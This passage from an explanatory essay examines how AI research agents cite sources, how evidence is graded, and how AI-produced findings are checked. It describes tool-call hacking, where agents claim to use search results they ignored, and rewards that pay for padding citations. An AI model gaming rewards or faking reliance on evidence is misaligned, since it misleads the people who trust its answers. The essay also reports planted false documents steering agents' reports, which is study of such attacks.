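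Even if every cited source supports its claim, the model may have ignored the sources and answered from memory. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure called tool-call hacking. Developers often reward research agents for making correctly formatted search calls and giving the right final answer. A model that already knows the answer can earn both rewards without using anything the search returns.

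To show that DeepResearcher, an earlier agent, could ignore its search results, Ma and colleagues replaced them with the single word "content". The agent still wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check. Ma and colleagues print one such step and report that the pattern was consistent, but they don't give a count. They also retrained DeepResearcher with more tools and found that it made 94.6 percent of its calls to web search and only 3.2 percent to the web page reader. This suggests that the agent used its tools badly, but not that it ignored their results.

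Their remedy is to test during training whether the model relies on the evidence it cites. After each search, the model must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the passages that helped. Software checks that the cited identifiers exist, then picks one of these steps and alters the evidence.

If the model had answered "yes", the software replaces the cited passages with text on an unrelated subject and measures how probable "yes" is now:

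reward = P(yes | original passages) − P(yes | altered passages).

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.20, the model's reward is 0.70, but if it falls only to 0.88, the reward is 0.02, because the model's answer hardly depended on the passages. If the model answered "no", the software inserts a passage that another model wrote to look relevant, and rewards any rise in the probability of "yes".

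Another part of the reward depends on the final answer. Early in training, it mostly reflects how well the answer agrees with the cited evidence. As the model gets more questions right, the weight shifts towards whether the answer is correct. This suits a developer who wants accurate answers, but it weakens the pressure on the model to support them with evidence.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on seven sets of questions with short answers. When a judge model scored the answers, their agent was 4.2 to 10.6 percentage points more accurate than DeepResearcher with the same tools. Its lead was only 0.6 to 7.6 points when they measured word overlap with the reference answers. Training had rewarded the agent for answers that a judge marked correct, which may explain some of the difference between the two measures. Adding a useless tool also hurt the agent's performance less. On a set of biomedical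 questions, the agent's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9 with the extra tool, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

These results are good evidence that the training made the agent more accurate, but weaker evidence about citation faithfulness, because the altered passages test only the verdict on whether a search was helpful. A model could learn to answer "no" to unrelated text and still take its final answer from memory. To rule this out, the researchers would have to alter the evidence in many runs and count how often the final answer changed. They also did not test long reports, where a passage may support only one sentence among dozens.

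Another problem is that the inserted passages have to look relevant but need not be true. The model gets a higher reward if a plausible but made-up passage makes it more likely to call the search results helpful. This may teach it to read the results, but not to question whether they are true.

### Cheaper supervision

DR Tulu's reinforcement learning took 70 days and about 27,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). In June 2026, *DEEPRUBRIC* presented a way to train a model of the same size with less computation. Its software starts with documents, rather than with a question and a guess at what a good answer should contain. It breaks a topic into smaller questions that the documents can answer, then writes one research question and a matching rubric from the result. A criterion about facts therefore comes with the passages that support it.

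The resulting model averaged 68.3 on three benchmarks after about 750 GPU-hours of training, while DR Tulu averaged 68.2 at its 1,900-step checkpoint, after about 9,700 GPU-hours. The difference in hours is partly due to different hardware and faster searches of a local collection, but the new model also needed about a seventh as many practice answers. The comparison leaves out DR Tulu's final version, whose published scores on the same benchmarks average 69.8.

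The researchers also tested the rubrics by changing three to five facts in each of 750 reports, such as names, dates or whether something had happened. A judge using the new rubrics scored the original report higher in 93.9 percent of pairs, compared with 86.8 percent for rubrics written from the question and passages retrieved with it. This matters because a reward can discourage false claims only if it falls when an answer contains them. However, one missing condition, such as the very low vitamin D levels in Okafor's trial, is harder to detect than several wrong facts, and the researchers did not test for missing conditions separately.

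In *ATTRICITE* (September 2026), Choi, Guo and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, without using a rubric or a judge model. They took passages from computer science papers, each with a single citation, and blanked out the citation. The model then searched Semantic Scholar for the missing paper. It scored 1 if it chose the paper the original author had cited and 0 otherwise.

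The trained model can choose only from papers that the search has returned, so it cannot invent one. Training on only 350 passages raised its accuracy from 49.4 to 59.8 percent on 299 passages from later papers. Taking the top search result for the first eight significant words of each passage gave 35.5 percent. Gemma 4 31B, a much larger model without this training, reached 72.0 percent, so a developer who can afford it would do better to use it.

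Choi and colleagues treat finding the source an author cited as a step towards faithful attribution, and leave a separate system to check whether that source supports the passage. Their reward therefore counts the author's citation as correct even when the cited paper doesn't support the passage. This can matter, since Baethge and Jergas estimate that 8 percent of medical citations are seriously wrong, although the rate in computer science may differ. The reward also gives no credit for finding a better paper that the author overlooked.

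### Checked support or the appearance of support

Many of these systems also reward features that only make an answer look well sourced. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, a tenth of the total reward depends on how many tool calls the model makes, up to six, whether or not it uses the results. Ma and colleagues blame this kind of incentive for tool-call hacking. The citation reward, adapted from DR Tulu's, also gives extra credit for spreading citations through the answer and for citing up to six different passages. A model with two excellent sources can therefore earn slightly more by adding four that it doesn't need. If nobody checked the sources, such a bonus could reward fake citations too. Naboulsi's simple preference model favoured answers with more citations whether or not they were real.

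Rewards for appearance are useful because they take almost no computation and encourage the model to mark citations in a form that software can read, which a judge needs in order to check them. Shao and colleagues found that their format reward reached its maximum early in training and had little effect after that. Developers can therefore safely use features of appearance as a minimum requirement, as Ma and colleagues do when they give a reward of −1 to any run with an invalid format. Bonuses that keep growing with the number of citations or searches are harder to justify.

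A reward for checked support is harder to earn dishonestly, but how much harder depends on how strictly the judge reads. The instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* allow full marks when "most information" in a statement comes from the source, and half marks when a small portion contradicts it. They also describe a fully supported statement as almost identical to the source, which favours copying. When Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on questions about genetic diseases, they told the judge that if only a source's title was available, the source should count as support when the title suggested that the paper was relevant. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, had to fail a sentence that changed even a slight detail. A reward based on their rule would reject some fair paraphrases, but it would also stop rewarding models for citing Okafor to support "vitamin D supplements prevent colds".

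The best argument for accepting weaker checks is that strict ones cost more, but random checks could reduce that cost. Ma and colleagues alter the evidence at only one step in each run. A developer could similarly have a strict judge read five randomly chosen claims in each answer instead of all 36 or so, cutting the judge's work by about 86 percent. The scores would be noisier, but the model couldn't predict which claims the judge would read. Shao and colleagues did not try this, so it is unclear whether the noise would slow learning too much.

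Strict checking is worth the effort because it targets quotation errors, which remain common even when every source exists. But it would still give full marks to an answer that cited Brandt's survey of 40 health-food customers for the claim that vitamin D prevents colds.

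## How much evidence does a claim need, and can an AI system judge it?

Anyone who reads Brandt's survey can see that 40 satisfied customers prove little. But a citation to careful, peer-reviewed research can also mislead if later research has changed the conclusion or if the answer leaves out conflicting research.

### Three analyses of one question

*Vitamin D supplementation to prevent acute respiratory tract infections* (Martineau, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2017) pooled 25 randomised trials and concluded that supplements protect against these infections, which include colds, flu and pneumonia. It reported an odds ratio of 0.88, meaning that the odds of an infection (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) were 12 percent lower with vitamin D than with a placebo. It rated the evidence as high quality.

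*Vitamin D supplementation to prevent acute respiratory infections* (2021), an update with more trials, found a smaller benefit. Jolliffe, Camargo and colleagues (2025) published a second update under the same title. The last column below converts each ratio into numbers of people, assuming that 49.6 of every 100 would catch an infection without vitamin D, the rate in the placebo groups of the 2025 analysis.

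| Published | Trials | People | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Fewer people infected per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 25 | 10,933 | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.96) | 3.2 (1.0 to 5.2) |
| 2021 | 37 | 46,166 | 0.92 (0.86 to 0.99) | 2.1 (0.3 to 3.8) |
| 2025 | 40 | 61,589 | 0.94 (0.88 to 1.00) | 1.5 (0 to 3.2) |

Suppose an AI system says today that vitamin D protects against respiratory infections, and cites Martineau. The source exists, supports the claim and is a well-conducted review of randomised trials. But the reader won't learn that the estimated benefit has since halved, that the confidence interval now reaches 1, or that Jolliffe and colleagues lowered their rating of the evidence to moderate.

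The evidence is consistent with a small benefit or none, so it would also be wrong to answer that trials have shown vitamin D to be useless. The estimate barely changed between 2021 and 2025, and the newer result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). When Jolliffe and colleagues pooled the same trials with a different statistical model, the result narrowly met the threshold (p = 0.047).

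The evidence changed more for people with very low vitamin D levels, the group that benefited in Okafor's invented trial. In 2017, Martineau and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.30 among those who took daily or weekly doses. In the larger 2025 analysis, the ratio for people with equally low levels was 0.98, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.20. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the later one also includes people who took large occasional doses. But a system that revised Tom's sentence to say that vitamin D helps people who are very deficient would now rely on a finding that the larger analysis did not reproduce.

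### Misleading selections from good research

A writer can also mislead by citing sound sources selectively. Martineau and colleagues counted five earlier meta-analyses, of which two had found significant protection and three had not. An answer that cited only those two could mislead readers even though it would contain no citation errors.

The same thing can happen within one paper. Jolliffe and colleagues divided their data into 20 overlapping subgroups, using factors such as age and dose, and found significant protection in four. In one of these, children aged 1 to 15, the odds of infection were 26 percent lower. But a further analysis found no good evidence that the effect depended on age. *The 2024 Endocrine Society Guideline on Vitamin D*, an appraisal published in 2026, reports both findings. An answer that gave only the first finding would be accurate but would probably leave a parent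 too confident.

Reviews by experts can have the same faults. *The Modulatory Role of Vitamin D in the Molecular Mechanisms of Sepsis* (Vincenzi, Crobu and colleagues, 2026) cites Martineau's analysis as evidence of a protective benefit. It calls the trial results mixed, but its discussion of respiratory infections doesn't mention the 2025 update. Another review from the same month, *From Routine Supplementation to Targeted Repletion*, concludes that the update is evidence against recommending vitamin D to the general population for this purpose. But it wrongly describes the update as incorporating six additional trials. Jolliffe and colleagues found six but obtained data from only three.

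Some randomised trials are weak too, and a system that accepted any randomised trial would accept them. One trial in the 2025 analysis enrolled 54 adolescent swimmers, but only 25 contributed data.

A retracted paper should be easier to handle because the retraction is public, but a copy in a search collection may lack the notice, and retracting a study does not correct the reviews that used it. If a journal retracted one of the 40 trials, the 2025 analysis would still include its data until someone repeated the calculation. Those data would hardly affect the result if they came from one of the smallest trials, which had about 30 participants, but could affect it greatly if they came from either of the two with about 16,000.

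### How GRADE rates a body of evidence

Many health researchers rate evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Cochrane has adopted it, and Schünemann and Higgins describe it in Cochrane's handbook. Researchers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. High means they are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate, according to *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from NHMRC, Australia's medical research council. Very low means the true effect is likely to be substantially different from the estimate, according to Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021).

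Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Researchers then lower it by one level for a serious concern, or two for a very serious one, for any of five reasons:

| Reason | Meaning | The vitamin D trials in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran the studies could distort the results | Some trials lost a third or more of their participants, but leaving out the doubtful trials hardly changed the estimate |
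| Inconsistency | The studies disagree by more than chance would explain | Modest disagreement |
| Indirectness | The studies concern different people, treatments or outcomes from the claim | The main result covers all respiratory infections, so it is indirect evidence about colds |
| Imprecision | There are too few data to pin down the effect | Anything from no benefit to about 3 fewer infections per 100 people |
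| Publication bias | Studies with unwelcome results may be missing | Small trials showed suspiciously large benefits |

Jolliffe and colleagues lowered their rating because of possible publication bias. Small trials that found no benefit may never have been published, which would make even the modest estimate of 0.94 too favourable.

Non-randomised studies start with a low rating, because people who choose a treatment tend to differ from those who don't. Researchers can raise the rating if such studies are rigorous and show a large effect, or an effect that grows with the dose, according to *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a guide to a simplified version of the system. Studies with no comparison group almost always drop to very low, as Brandt's survey would.

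The rating depends on the claim as well as the type of study. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study, with no comparison group, of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy. It found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and bowel perforation in 0.85 per 1,000. These events hardly ever happen within a given month to people who haven't had the procedure, so the study is high-certainty evidence of harm, even though a filter that rejected every study without a comparison group would exclude it.

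### Five standard deviations

Particle physicists normally claim to have discovered a new particle only if a result lies at least five standard deviations from what they would expect without it. If the particle does not exist, a chance fluctuation that large in the expected direction should occur about once in 3.5 million tries. Physicists look for particles at many different energies, so a weaker standard would produce frequent false discoveries.

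By this measure, Martineau's 2017 result was about 3 standard deviations from no effect, and the 2025 result is about 1.9. If the true effect is as small as the latest estimate, medical researchers would need roughly seven times as much data, or more than 400,000 participants, to reach five standard deviations. Waiting for that much data would often leave patients without a useful treatment.

A five-sigma rule also protects only against chance. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, a result significant at about six standard deviations. The main cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable. Most physicists had doubted the result from the start, because it contradicted so much other evidence.

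### Why surprising claims need more

Bayes' rule shows how much difference such doubts should make:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true.

The same evidence can justify believing a plausible claim but not a surprising one. Suppose a trial finds fewer colds among people who wear copper bracelets, and this result is 20 times likelier if the bracelets work than if they don't. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 99 that the bracelets work, or a 1 percent chance, now has odds of 20 to 99, or about 17 percent. Someone who began with even odds now has odds of 20 to 1, or about 95 percent.

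A second independent trial of the same strength would raise the sceptic's confidence from 17 to 80 percent, and a third would raise it to 99 percent. But the trials have to be independent. Five articles that all repeat Martineau's result add no evidence, so an answer with five citations may have no more support than an answer with one.

Critics object that starting odds protect established opinion from challenge. In the 1980s, many doctors resisted the idea, later shown to be correct, that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. A defender of Bayes' rule can reply that enough evidence overcomes any starting odds except zero. Someone who began at odds of 1 to 9,999 would be 94 percent confident after four trials like the one above. But people who find a claim absurd are less likely to pay for those trials, and they may explain away the results.

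This objection applies to language models too. How plausible a model rates a claim depends largely on its training text, in which the established view usually appears far more often than a recent challenge to it. It would be safer for a system to report how strong the evidence is and, separately, how surprising the claim is, so that readers can weigh the evidence against their own view of how likely the claim was beforehand. GRADE rates only the strength of the evidence, since none of its five reasons for lowering a rating is that a claim is surprising.

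### The cost of being wrong

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the amount of evidence a claim needs should also depend on what happens if the claim is false. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis inductive risk. Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices that scientists make earlier, such as how to classify ambiguous tissue samples in a study of a toxic chemical.

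Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people weigh the consequences of error. This approach is attractive for an AI system, which usually has no information about what the reader will do with its answer. But the system still has to choose which studies to mention and when to stop searching, and Douglas's argument applies to those choices.

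The trials found no increase in serious adverse events, so a healthy adult who takes an ordinary dose of vitamin D for no benefit has mostly wasted some money. But the same false claim, that vitamin D prevents infections, could seriously harm someone who reads it in an AI system's answer and skips a flu vaccine as a result. GRADE separates how certain the evidence is from what people should do about it. According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), panels generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, and they state the values behind their advice.

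### Can AI systems make these judgements?

Comparing a model's ratings with those of experts is difficult because experts often disagree. Guyatt and colleagues report that researchers using RoB 2, a leading tool for assessing bias in trials, often reach different verdicts on the same trial. Review teams also set different thresholds. One team counted a trial as high-risk if it had one serious flaw. Two others, rating non-randomised studies, required two and three serious flaws. Guyatt and colleagues think a threshold of one or two is reasonable, but they doubt anyone will ever know how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias. A model could therefore match one team closely and contradict another. A fair test would compare the model with several teams and check its reasons as well as its ratings.

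A system also has to state the conditions under which a finding holds, since omitting them turns a narrow result into a general one. Both commercial systems in the SciTrue test often omitted them, and either could have turned Okafor's result into a claim about everyone.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a convincing but false document can mislead research agents. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers had a language model write a false conclusion and supporting documents, and generate the institutions credited with them. They added the documents to the material that two open-source agents could retrieve, but not to the public web, and ran each agent with three different models.

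None of the agents reached the false conclusions without these documents. With one document, an average of 54.7 percent of reports adopted the false conclusion as their own. (Reports that only mentioned or rebutted it did not count.) Adding more documents made little difference, and the average was 61.0 percent with three and 58.3 percent with five. The presentation and timing mattered more:

| What the researchers varied | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
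|---|---|
| Style of document | Scientific paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
| Apparent authority of the institution | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| When the agent received it | Before the research 40.5%, during it 44.2%, just before writing the report 85.5% |

The agents trusted documents that looked like scientific papers the most, and anyone with a language model can now make a document look like one. They were much more vulnerable to a document they saw just before writing, perhaps because they no longer had a chance to find anything that contradicted it.

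Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27 percent of reports when given one document and 54 percent when given three. The rate was only 8 percent when the three documents came from institutions with little apparent authority. Zhu and colleagues had to supply the documents as local files, which Gemini may weight more heavily than web pages, so these rates may not apply to ordinary searches.

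Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all classified as false. Those five included the three models that ran the agents, so a model can reject a document when asked about it directly and still rely on it while writing a long report. Because of how the documents were selected, the five models' agreement doesn't show that models are good at spotting false documents.

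These percentages depend on the agent having a false document to read, and the study doesn't measure how often agents encounter one on the web. Some of the conclusions may also have been hard to call false. In a pilot, one document's conclusion was that trust companies would become the fastest-growing part of China's financial industry, a prediction nobody can fully check yet.

### What would help?

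Source filters, such as OpenEvidence's restriction to vetted medical literature, remove some weak evidence. They would exclude Zhu's documents if they checked that the publication was real. A filter based on how scholarly sources look would favour the documents that misled the agents most. Even a good filter would let in Martineau's analysis, and one that admitted only recent reviews would let in the review by Vincenzi and colleagues.

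Retractions are easy to check for, because software can compare each citation's DOI with a list of retracted papers. The software should do this when the system answers, since a journal may have retracted a paper after the system's collection was built. For a meta-analysis, it should ideally check the included trials too. These checks can't catch a paper that should be retracted but hasn't been, or one like Martineau's that is sound but out of date. The GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook* has a notice that a newer book is replacing it, but research articles rarely come with such a warning.

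The best way to avoid citing a superseded review is to run a second search for contrary or newer evidence. A system about to cite Martineau could look for later meta-analyses on the same question, and would find two with almost the same title. This search is less useful against an invented result, because a study that never took place will have no published rebuttal. In that case the system needs to look for independent confirmation and, if it finds none, treat that as a reason to leave the claim out.

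Zhu and colleagues tried two versions of this on one of their agents, which had adopted the false conclusion in 60 to 76 percent of reports, depending on the model. Prompting it to treat information as unverified until other sources confirmed it reduced this to between 37 and 57 percent. Having a second agent recheck the finished report claim by claim reduced it to between 20 and 58 percent. Using both methods worked best with two of the models, reaching 15 percent with one of them, but gave 62 percent with the third, worse than either method alone. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation. Developers should probably give the second agent a different collection, though the researchers did not test this.

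Stating the certainty beside the citation helps readers even when the system has found the right source. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* summarises GRADE's standard wording for this. A treatment "reduces" a risk if certainty is high, "probably reduces" it if moderate and "may reduce" it if low. At the lowest level, its effects are "very uncertain". A system can copy the rating from a systematic review, which is safer than inventing one. It should also give the date, because ratings can change, as the one for vitamin D did from high in 2017 to moderate in 2025. Tom's sentence might then become: "Vitamin D supplements probably make little or no difference to most people's risk of a respiratory infection (moderate certainty; 40 trials, searched to April 2024)."

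## What supports a finding that no source has reported before?

On the day Okafor finished analysing the trial, nobody could have cited a source for its result. Wikipedia would have excluded the result as original research, and a system built on "no source, no assertion" would have deleted it. A journal would have asked for Okafor's methods and data. AI systems now produce new results in mathematics and biology, and what should accompany such a result depends on the kind of claim:

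| New claim | What can replace a citation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true | A proof that a computer has checked | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Existing data contain a pattern | The data and code, so that others can re-run the analysis | Whether the pattern is a fluke, and what it means |
| A treatment has an effect | An experiment with a plan registered in advance, then a replication by another group | Whether the effect holds elsewhere |
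| Nobody has reported this before | A search of papers and patents, and dated records | Unpublished work |

The time and money needed to check a finding also vary by field. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic notes that most of AI's recent discoveries have come in fields where verification is relatively fast, such as mathematics, and that verification is slower and more expensive in the life sciences.

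### A proof that a computer has checked

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, proposes reducing language models' mistakes in mathematics by having them write formal proofs in a language such as Lean. A Lean file contains the definitions, the theorem and the steps of the proof, and a program checks that each step follows from what came before. In August 2026, OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten results on long-standing problems. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", the word that marks a skipped step in Lean.

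Nobody has to trust the model that wrote such a proof, or even read the proof, but Lean checks only the statement it receives. Goldbach's unproved conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalising it for positive numbers typed "less than 2" by mistake, the statement would be trivially true, because no positive even number is less than 2, and Lean would accept a very short proof. A mathematician still has to read the theorem's statement and definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says that its staff helped to formalise the August proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* points out that mathematicians must also judge the novelty and attribution of a formally correct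 proof.

OpenAI's next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version. If each family has one main result, more than 200 main results lack one.

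When a new finding is a proof, somebody has to read it. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. The day after the October release, the company removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Lean, a proof assistant, is good at catching sign errors and similar mistakes.

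The number of problems the model attempted also matters more for these proofs. OpenAI gave it about 4,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Suppose, for illustration, that the model correctly solved 300 of them, and that 2 percent of its wrong proofs looked good enough to get through OpenAI's selection. Then

wrong proofs published = 3,700 × 0.02 = 74,

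and about a fifth of the 374 published proofs would be wrong. A complete Lean proof is equally sound whether it was the model's first attempt or its thousandth. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many problems it had tried without success, so the October figure is an improvement.

OpenAI also published estimates of the computing power it used. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the company did not publish the prompts or name the model, although the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians it consulted, had urged companies to disclose both. The panel has not endorsed the results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the panel called the release the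 start of a process because people still need time to understand the work. Early reports mention no independent confirmation of the major results, and a full review could take months or years.

### Code that others can re-run

Researchers can support a new finding, such as one about mouse brains, by publishing the data and code they used. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name from the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives the system a dataset and a research objective. Its agents analyse the data and search the literature for up to 12 hours, and it then writes three or four reports. Every statement in a report must cite either a paper or a notebook, which is a file containing the code for an analysis and its output. Readers who doubt a number can run the code themselves.

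Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted:

| Basis of the statement | Rated accurate | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation of the two together | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The paper gives the percentages and the total, and the other numbers follow from them. With only 19 interpretations, the true accuracy for that type could plausibly be between about 36 and 77 percent. At the overall rate, about 5 of the 25 claims behind a typical Kosmos discovery would be wrong.

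The paper's abstract calls the scientists independent, but Edison's staff ran the evaluation. Everyone credited in the paper with evaluating Kosmos's output is a coauthor, though other people may have rated the 102 statements. The raters did their own analysis or literature search and compared the results, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. This is a sensible way to test whether the statements are true, but it doesn't test whether the notebooks support them, which is what linking every statement to a notebook is meant to show.

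One of Kosmos's runs shows why interpretations are harder to get right. Researchers had cooled mice by activating certain brain cells, which protected the animals from brain injury, and Kosmos analysed chemicals in their brains. It concluded that the brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, rather than making new ones. Its measurements matched the researchers' own almost exactly. But the dataset recorded only how much of each chemical was present, and telling the two processes apart requires measuring how fast each one runs. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion is therefore not definitive. Someone could re-run the notebook and get the same numbers without noticing this problem.

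Other researchers have since tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation biology, in one case by simulating what chance alone would produce. They conclude in *When AI Does Science* (2025) that such systems are promising but need auditing.

### Two rejected papers

Experts who know a question well can catch errors that a re-run can't. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, then had researchers who wrote those papers review the results as they would a conference submission. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to rented processors. They did all the engineering without help and supplied code that reproduced every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments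 to make their conclusions look better.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had to design a detector that would warn when a model received data unlike its training data. The agent tested six statistics, found that none worked well enough, and argued that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap", because the failure of a few signals is little evidence about the rest. Reviewers of the other paper objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied. Each experiment was traceable, but the agents had chosen experiments that could not answer their research questions.

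AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were working, but they mixed the serious ones with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. Rejection was the right verdict on these two papers, but a reviewer that rejected everything would also have rejected them, so the study can't show whether AI reviewers recognise good research.

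Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. However, they have released the reviews so others can judge them, and a second system using GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems with one of the questions. The team plans to test newer models.

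Ordinary peer review is a weaker check. The NeurIPS conference has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. A developer could submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that got in. A detailed review by people who have spent months on the same question is far more informative, but it takes days, and few questions have such people available.

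### Flukes and new data

Re-running an analysis on the same data will also reproduce a fluke. The average Kosmos run includes 166 data analysis tasks. If each tested for a single nonexistent effect at the usual 0.05 threshold, about eight would still produce a significant result. Researchers guard against this by registering their plans in advance, as Naboulsi did in the study of fabricated citations. An AI system could do the same by finding a pattern in one dataset and recording exactly what it expects to find in another before looking at it.

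Mitchener and colleagues did part of this for a finding about ageing. Kosmos reported that neurons in a vulnerable region of the mouse brain lose enzymes called flippases with age, which may prompt immune cells to remove the neurons. The researchers had Edison's data analysis agent test this claim five times on the original data, and every test supported it. That mostly shows that the agent is consistent. They also tested the claim on data that a different group had collected, and found the same but smaller changes. This is better evidence that the enzymes decline, but only a laboratory experiment could show that immune cells remove neurons for that reason.

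The obvious way to test a molecule designed by an AI system is to make it and see whether it works. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, and that the designs worked for 14 of them in tests by two outside laboratories. These tests are much stronger evidence than a computer's prediction, but Anthropic reported the results itself and so decided what to include.

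### Evidence that a finding is new

A correct result may not be new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, the model had instead found ten existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website about the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and could refute it because the earlier work was in print.

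Disputes about unpublished work are harder to settle. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) also reports that no journal has reviewed the work and that Anthropic's scientists don't yet know what the system does.

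Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says that the group had used Claude regularly for the past three years and had shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. They had also told it about their analysis of a 2022 experiment that Anthropic's agents later used to support their finding. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material.

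Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre accepts that he can't be sure his work played any part, and that it could have been a coincidence.

Neither side disputes that the pattern exists, and if they found it independently, that is good evidence that it is real. Both could be right about whether it was new, because a literature search would not have found Mestre's unpublished manuscript. But in 2023 a company he had advised filed for a patent on a group of reverse transcriptases that included these enzymes. The filing may not mention the RNA molecules and the protein that accompany the enzyme, and Anthropic describes finding those as Claude's main contribution. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field already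 knew about the systems. Anyone planning to announce a discovery in such a small field should therefore search patents and ask a few specialists first.

Whether Claude depended on Mestre's work is a question of faithfulness, like whether an answer depended on the source it cites. The New York Times reviewed messages and other records that seem to show Claude was heavily involved in his research. These records support his account of what he shared, but they don't show that Anthropic trained on it. Anthropic has the evidence that could settle the question, including the training data, the exact prompts and the agents' logs. The parents' argument in *Schaffer*, about facts known mainly to the other side, is stronger here because Mestre has no right to see Anthropic's records.

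Anthropic could let an outside auditor examine them. It could also repeat the search with a model it finished training before Mestre shared his findings. If that model found the pattern, that would show Claude did not need his drafts. If it failed, the result would be ambiguous, because older models are also less capable.

Anthropic could give Mestre credit without waiting for an answer. Scientists often cite earlier work they learned of only after finishing their own. Anthropic could cite the patent filing to show that he found the enzymes first, without conceding that Claude learned about them from him.

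## Do readers check the sources, and who answers for a false one?

Anyone who gets an AI answer with links can open its sources, but most people don't. Those who do aren't always checking the answer, and a citation can make an answer more convincing even to people who never open the source.

### How often people open the sources

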